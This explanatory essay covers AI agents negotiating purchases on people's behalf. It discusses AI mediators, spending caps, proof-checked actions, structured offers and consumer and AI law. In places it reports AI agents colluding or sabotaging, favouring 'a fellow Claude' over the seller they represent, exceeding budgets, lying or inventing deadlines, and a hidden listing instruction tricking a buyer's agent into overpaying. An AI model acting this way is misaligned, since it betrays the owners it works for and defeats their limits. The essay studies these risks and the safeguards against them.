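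Another risk is that agents cooperate too well. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports collusion, sabotage and coordination failures in experiments with groups of Claude agents. A buyer might not want his agent to feel any kinship with the seller's. In Project Deal, one employee let her agent buy itself a present, and it offered $3 for ping-pong balls. The seller's agent expressed delight that they were going to "a fellow Claude". The deal was harmless, but the seller's agent was supposed to represent the seller.

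### What the owner gives up

An agent protects its owner from emotional pressure mainly by keeping him out of the conversation. If it has to ask him before accepting a deal, some of that pressure can come back. The agent may report that the seller needs the money for rent and wants an answer in ten minutes, which affects him about as much as hearing it from her. If it never asks him, he can't stop it from making a purchase he doesn't want, such as a second snowboard. Project Deal's agents ran with no human involvement once trading began, and Anthropic says it would not recommend this outside an experiment.

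Whether to delegate depends partly on how often each kind of failure happens and how much it costs. Suppose a buyer can get a bicycle for $55 if he stays calm, but 30% of the time he gives in to pressure and pays $65. Giving in then costs him an average of $3 per deal. An agent bargains as well as he does when calm, but a seller occasionally tricks it into paying $100, which is $45 too much. On average, the agent saves him money if this happens in fewer than one in 15 deals (3 ÷ 45).

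A buyer probably has a much better idea of how often he gives in to people than of how often his AI agent does, because a tricked agent may report a bad price of $100 in the same tone as a good price of $55. The agent's past record is also a poor guide, because thousands of buyers may use the same model, and a new trick that works on one of their agents could work on most of the others the same day. Human buyers have different weaknesses, so a seller who finds a way to pressure one must start again with the next.

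## Which safeguards work without relying on the negotiator's skill?

Training and warnings help only if people remember to use them, and AI agents have weaknesses of their own. Other safeguards change the deal or the rules. A neutral third party can improve an agreement after both sides have made it, software can block payments above a limit, and the law can penalize lying. The best experimental evidence is for neutral third parties, though they help people who missed a good trade more than people who fell for a lie.

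### Improving a deal after it is made

Howard Raiffa proposed the post-settlement settlement in 1985. Two parties negotiate as usual and reach a deal. A neutral third party then talks with each of them privately and suggests a revised deal, which replaces the original only if both accept.

Suppose the bicycle buyer has agreed to pay $55 and collect the bicycle. Before the deal, he had good reason to hide that he starts a new job on Monday, because the seller could have held out for more. Now she can't raise the price without his consent. He can safely tell a neutral neighbour that delivery is worth $20 to him, and the seller can admit that it would cost her only $5. As before, he gains 90 − p dollars and she gains p − 45 at a price of p with delivery. Each gains $15 from the original deal, so both prefer the new one if:

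60 < p < 75

The neighbour might propose $67.50, which gives each of them $22.50. This is what they would have gained by being open from the start.

Secrets still keep some of their value. If the buyer says that delivery is worth only $9 to him, the range seems to run from $60 to $64. A neighbour who picks the middle will propose $62, and the buyer will gain $28 instead of $22.50. Yang and Nyarko discuss a similar objection, that the procedure is just another negotiation in which each side has a better fallback. Some research suggests that a better fallback does not make people more open, and may make them less so. Yang and Nyarko answer that the parties have already used their secrets to bargain over the price, and the first deal protects what they gained.

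Earlier attempts to use the procedure had disappointing results. In a 2016 study that Yang and Nyarko cite, 163 pairs had missed possible gains, but only 52 entered the post-settlement phase and 21 improved their deal. The software in such studies calculated better deals from preferences people had stated before negotiating, although their preferences could change as they talked. People also had to resume bargaining with each other, which some found unpleasant.

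### An AI as the neutral party

Yang and Nyarko tried to avoid both problems by having a language model interview people after they made a deal. In January 2026, they had 344 people in the United States negotiate in pairs over a web domain that a geography teacher had bought by mistake and a small-business owner wanted. Participants received $3, plus a bonus of up to $3 depending on how good the final agreement was for them.

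Some pairs kept the deal they made. For the other pairs, GPT-4.1 interviewed each person privately for three minutes. It could read the agreement and the pair's conversation but not their confidential instructions, though people were free to share anything from those. It then used both interviews to draft a new agreement. This resembles the one-text procedure from *Getting to Yes*, except that the parties already had a deal to fall back on.

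Both people accepted the new agreement in 65 of 75 pairs (87%). On a 7-point scale, people in the AI group rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 on average, compared with 4.90 in the other group. They also considered the agreement fairer and were happier with the negotiation process.

The AI kept the price the same in 73 of the 75 proposals. It mostly added practical terms, such as when the buyer would pay and who would handle the transfer. Only 12 of these pairs had included anything besides the price in their own agreement, and most of those additions just restated the price or who would own the domain.

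Yang and Nyarko conclude that the AI routinely found deals that left at least one person better off and neither worse off. Participants' acceptance of the new deals is weak evidence for this, although the inference is reasonable because anyone who disliked a deal could refuse it. Nobody transferred a domain, so the buyer lost nothing by promising to pay within a day. The researchers had also told participants that the AI would look for "win-win improvements" and that their bonus depended on the whole agreement. People may have accepted extra terms because they expected them to raise the bonus.

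The satisfaction scores have a similar problem. The comparison group had no interview, so some of the difference may come from the attention people received or from hearing that they had a win-win deal, as Yang and Nyarko acknowledge. A stronger test would assign each term a value in points, so that researchers could calculate whether both sides gained. Researchers could also offer some pairs a proposal that adds only harmless wording. If 80% of pairs accepted that too, the 87% acceptance rate would be much weaker evidence that the original proposals benefited both sides.

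### When one side has already lied

A post-settlement settlement does little for someone who has already believed a lie. Suppose the buyer agreed to pay $65 because the seller invented a rival buyer. The seller can refuse any proposal that lowers the price, so the procedure protects what she gained by lying. The neighbour might still arrange delivery, but the buyer won't get back the extra $10 he paid.

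The procedure works less well when the frame is cracked. An AI could suggest that the seller offer a refund if the frame turns out to be damaged, and a refusal might make the buyer suspicious. But the buyer is already bound by the deal, so he would need a legal reason to cancel it. The seller might also admit the crack to the AI in confidence. The AI would then have to break its promise of secrecy or help finalise a sale that it knows is unfair. One solution is to promise to keep each side's interests and limits secret, but not hidden defects, though dishonest sellers would then not mention the defects.

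The intermediary also has to be neutral. Yang and Nyarko call their AI an information fiduciary, meaning a party that receives private information and must not use it against the person who shared it. Lina Khan and David Pozen argued in 2019 that a company cannot be loyal to its users in this way while also owing loyalty to its shareholders. Andrew Tuch replied that the law often deals with people who have duties to several parties. Yang and Nyarko think Khan and Pozen's objection matters less for an AI that serves two people in one sale and doesn't make money from their information. It would matter a great deal if the shop selling the bicycle ran the AI.

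### Spending limits and when to ask

A buyer who sends an agent to negotiate can limit its spending in advance by giving it a payment card that declines anything over $70. The card works however persuasive the seller is. Writing "pay no more than $70" in the agent's prompt may not be enough, since some agents have exceeded their budgets in tests.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proposes a more general version. Before an agent can pay for something or send out information, it has to supply a mathematical proof that the action stays within its owner's limits. A separate program checks the proof and then either performs the action or returns the reason for refusing. In one example, an agent arranging a trip has to satisfy these conditions:

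spent ≤ 2,000
disclosed to ⊆ {consulate}
rating(h) ≥ 7 for every hotel h that it books

The symbol ⊆ means that the agent may share information only with the consulate. The spending total includes commitments, so the agent can't get around the limit by promising to pay later. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so a simple program can supervise a complicated agent.

These proofs depend on accurate information. If the seller lists a cracked frame as sound, a rule against buying damaged bicycles won't block the purchase. A limit on recipients also won't stop the agent from telling the seller too much, because the agent has to talk to her. The owner would need to limit which facts the agent can share.

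An agent can also ask its owner before acting, which the agents in Project Deal never did. Asking is most useful when the counterpart offers something the owner didn't mention. Suppose the seller wants $55 for the bicycle or $65 with delivery. The agent thinks there is a 30% chance that delivery is worth $20 to its owner, and that otherwise it is worth nothing. Without asking, it should choose the $55 offer. Asking would gain the owner $10 in 30% of cases, or $3 on average, so it is worthwhile if avoiding the interruption is worth less than $3 to him. To protect him from pressure, the agent could relay both offers but leave out the seller's story about her rent.

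### What agents could learn from lawyers

The October 2026 *Financial Times* report on Anthropic's consultations with law firms described other ideas the company is considering. According to Colliander's *AI ska förhandla din lön* (2026), Anthropic is considering how often agents should check with their users. It has also explored having users sign a document, much like a power of attorney, that sets out the agent's task and rules. It wants agents to be wary of each other without becoming paranoid. 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report, adds that Anthropic is studying "negotiation norms" for dealings between models. Anthropic declined to comment, and the norms do not seem to be public.

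Lawyers already combine loyalty to a client with limits on dishonesty. The American rule described earlier allows bluffs about a limit but not lies about material facts. Under that rule, a buyer's agent with a $70 limit could write "I can't go above $45", but probably couldn't invent a dealer who charges $45. Applying the rule to agents would prohibit most of the lies that people condemn, and the agent still wouldn't have to reveal its limit.

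A considerate agent may do almost as well for its owner as a ruthless one. In Anthropic's book market, the company told half of the agents to be ruthless and the other half to help everyone get a book they liked. According to Colliander, the ruthless agents did only 0.02 better on a scale from 0 to 1. But everyone in that market worked for the same company, and a stranger's agent might exploit a considerate one much more.

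Professional rules are also easier to enforce on people than on AI agents. A lawyer who lies can lose their licence, which an AI agent doesn't have. Anthropic's researchers compare agents with American stockbrokers, who must pass licensing exams and seek the best available price for a client. They suggest agents may need similar certification, plus a test of whether they have understood their client. One company's model may also represent both sides, as in Project Deal, which a lawyer generally can't do without the clients' informed consent.

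### Prices and offers that software can check

A shop's agent may estimate how much each customer is willing to pay and set the price accordingly. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) cites a study by Dubé and Misra, which estimated that such personalised prices would raise a company's profit by 19% compared with the best single price. The same prices would reduce consumers' total gains by 23%, although more than 60% of consumers would pay less. To reassure buyers, a shop could commit to a more restrained pricing rule and prove that its software followed it.

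Xie uses a theoretical model to show that this may not be enough. Suppose the seller's agent estimates that an item is worth mS to the buyer, and promises to leave him a share η of that value. The buyer's agent estimates mB and insists on at least a share σ. They can make a deal only if:

(1 − η)mS ≤ (1 − σ)mB

If both agents use a share of 20% and the seller's agent thinks the bicycle is worth $75 to the buyer, it asks for 0.8 × 75 = $60. If the buyer's agent thinks it is worth $70, it will pay at most $56. They fail to agree even though both use the same rule. The seller can prove that it followed the rule, but the proof does not show which estimate is right.

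Proof of the data behind an estimate could help settle that disagreement, but it could also help the shop justify a higher price. Proving how the software set a price also doesn't verify the agent's other claims, so the shop could still invent a rival buyer in the chat.

Another proposal is to separate binding offers from conversation. Agents enter the price and other terms in a form, so nobody has to work out from a long chat what they agreed. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) explains that this lets software detect when an agent makes a deal worse than its own alternative.

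*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) describes software that checks every offer before it reaches the other side and rejects any that break the agreed rules. These rules include a deadline that neither agent can change, so a seller's agent couldn't suddenly impose a ten-minute limit. It could still claim that another buyer was on the way.

The researchers tested the format on two small models, which had to divide two goods that each side valued differently. An even split would have yielded 75% of the highest possible joint gain. Deals made in free conversation averaged about 75% and 76% for the two models, compared with 78% and 83% for structured offers with checks. The second model did just as well without the checks, so most of its improvement came from the format, but the checks made both models' results more consistent. In a harder task with three agents, only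 one of 24 attempts succeeded, and the researchers could not be sure why. These trials show that structure can help confused agents, but none tested it against a counterpart trying to manipulate them.

A form can also prevent good trades. If it has no field for delivery, the bicycle buyer can't ask for delivery. A free-text field would let the buyer ask, but the seller's agent could still lie there.

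A separate AI could monitor that text and warn the buyer about deception, but more negotiations would then end without a deal. In one pairing in *Thinking Out Loud*, the share ending without a deal rose from about 8% to 41%. The monitor in that paper could read the seller's private reasoning, which a real buyer usually can't.

### What the law covers

Consumer law already prohibits many of these tactics when businesses use them on consumers. The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive practices, and specifically bans rushing consumers with false claims that an offer will end very soon. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. These rules still apply when software writes a business's messages. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for its chatbot's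 wrong answer about a discount. That was a mistake made outside any bargaining, but a deliberate lie would hardly be easier to excuse.

The EU's AI Act goes further and bans some manipulative AI systems. The ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques, but only if they seriously impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. According to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, the bans have applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) adds that the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026. National authorities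 are responsible for many systems, including most agents that a shop builds on another company's model.

Overpaying by $10 for a bicycle is probably not significant harm, but losing one's savings could be. It is less clear how the ban would apply to a company whose agent costs a million people $10 each.

Since August 2, 2026, providers have also had to make sure that people know when they are dealing directly with AI. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) confirms that national authorities can now enforce this. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain the rule but are not binding. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reads them as requiring an agent to identify itself at the moment of contact, not just in the fine print. A draft described by Conventus Law required an agent to identify itself whenever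 contact with a person was reasonably foreseeable. Stephenson Harwood notes that the duty covers only direct interaction with people, so two agents that deal only with each other fall outside it.

The rule does not require an agent to reveal its goal, which protected people better than a plain AI label in the persuasion experiments.

The table shows how these European rules might apply to a shop's AI agent.

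| What the agent does | Rule that could apply | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Lies about a cracked frame | Consumer law on misleading claims | Whether the buyer can prove what the shop knew, where that matters |
| Invents a ten-minute deadline | Consumer law's ban on false time limits | Whether the buyer can show the deadline was false |
| Hides that it is an AI | AI Act's disclosure rule | When it is obvious enough that no notice is needed |
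| Uses guilt to raise the price | Consumer law on aggressive practices; AI Act's ban on manipulation | How much pressure and harm is enough |
| Tricks the buyer's AI agent | Consumer law and contract law | Whether deceiving software counts as deceiving its owner |

Most of these rules don't apply to a private person selling her own bicycle, though the buyer may still be able to cancel the contract if the seller lied.

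A spending limit can prevent losses that would be hard to resolve in court. Anthropic said in April 2026 that legal frameworks for AI agents that make deals on people's behalf do not yet exist. Ordinary contract law still applies, but it does not clearly settle who bears a loss. If a hidden instruction in a shop's listing leads a buyer's agent to pay $100 for a $55 bicycle, the shop may argue that the buyer authorised the agent to make the purchase. The buyer may answer that he never agreed to that price and that the shop tricked the agent. A spending limit of $70 would have blocked the payment.
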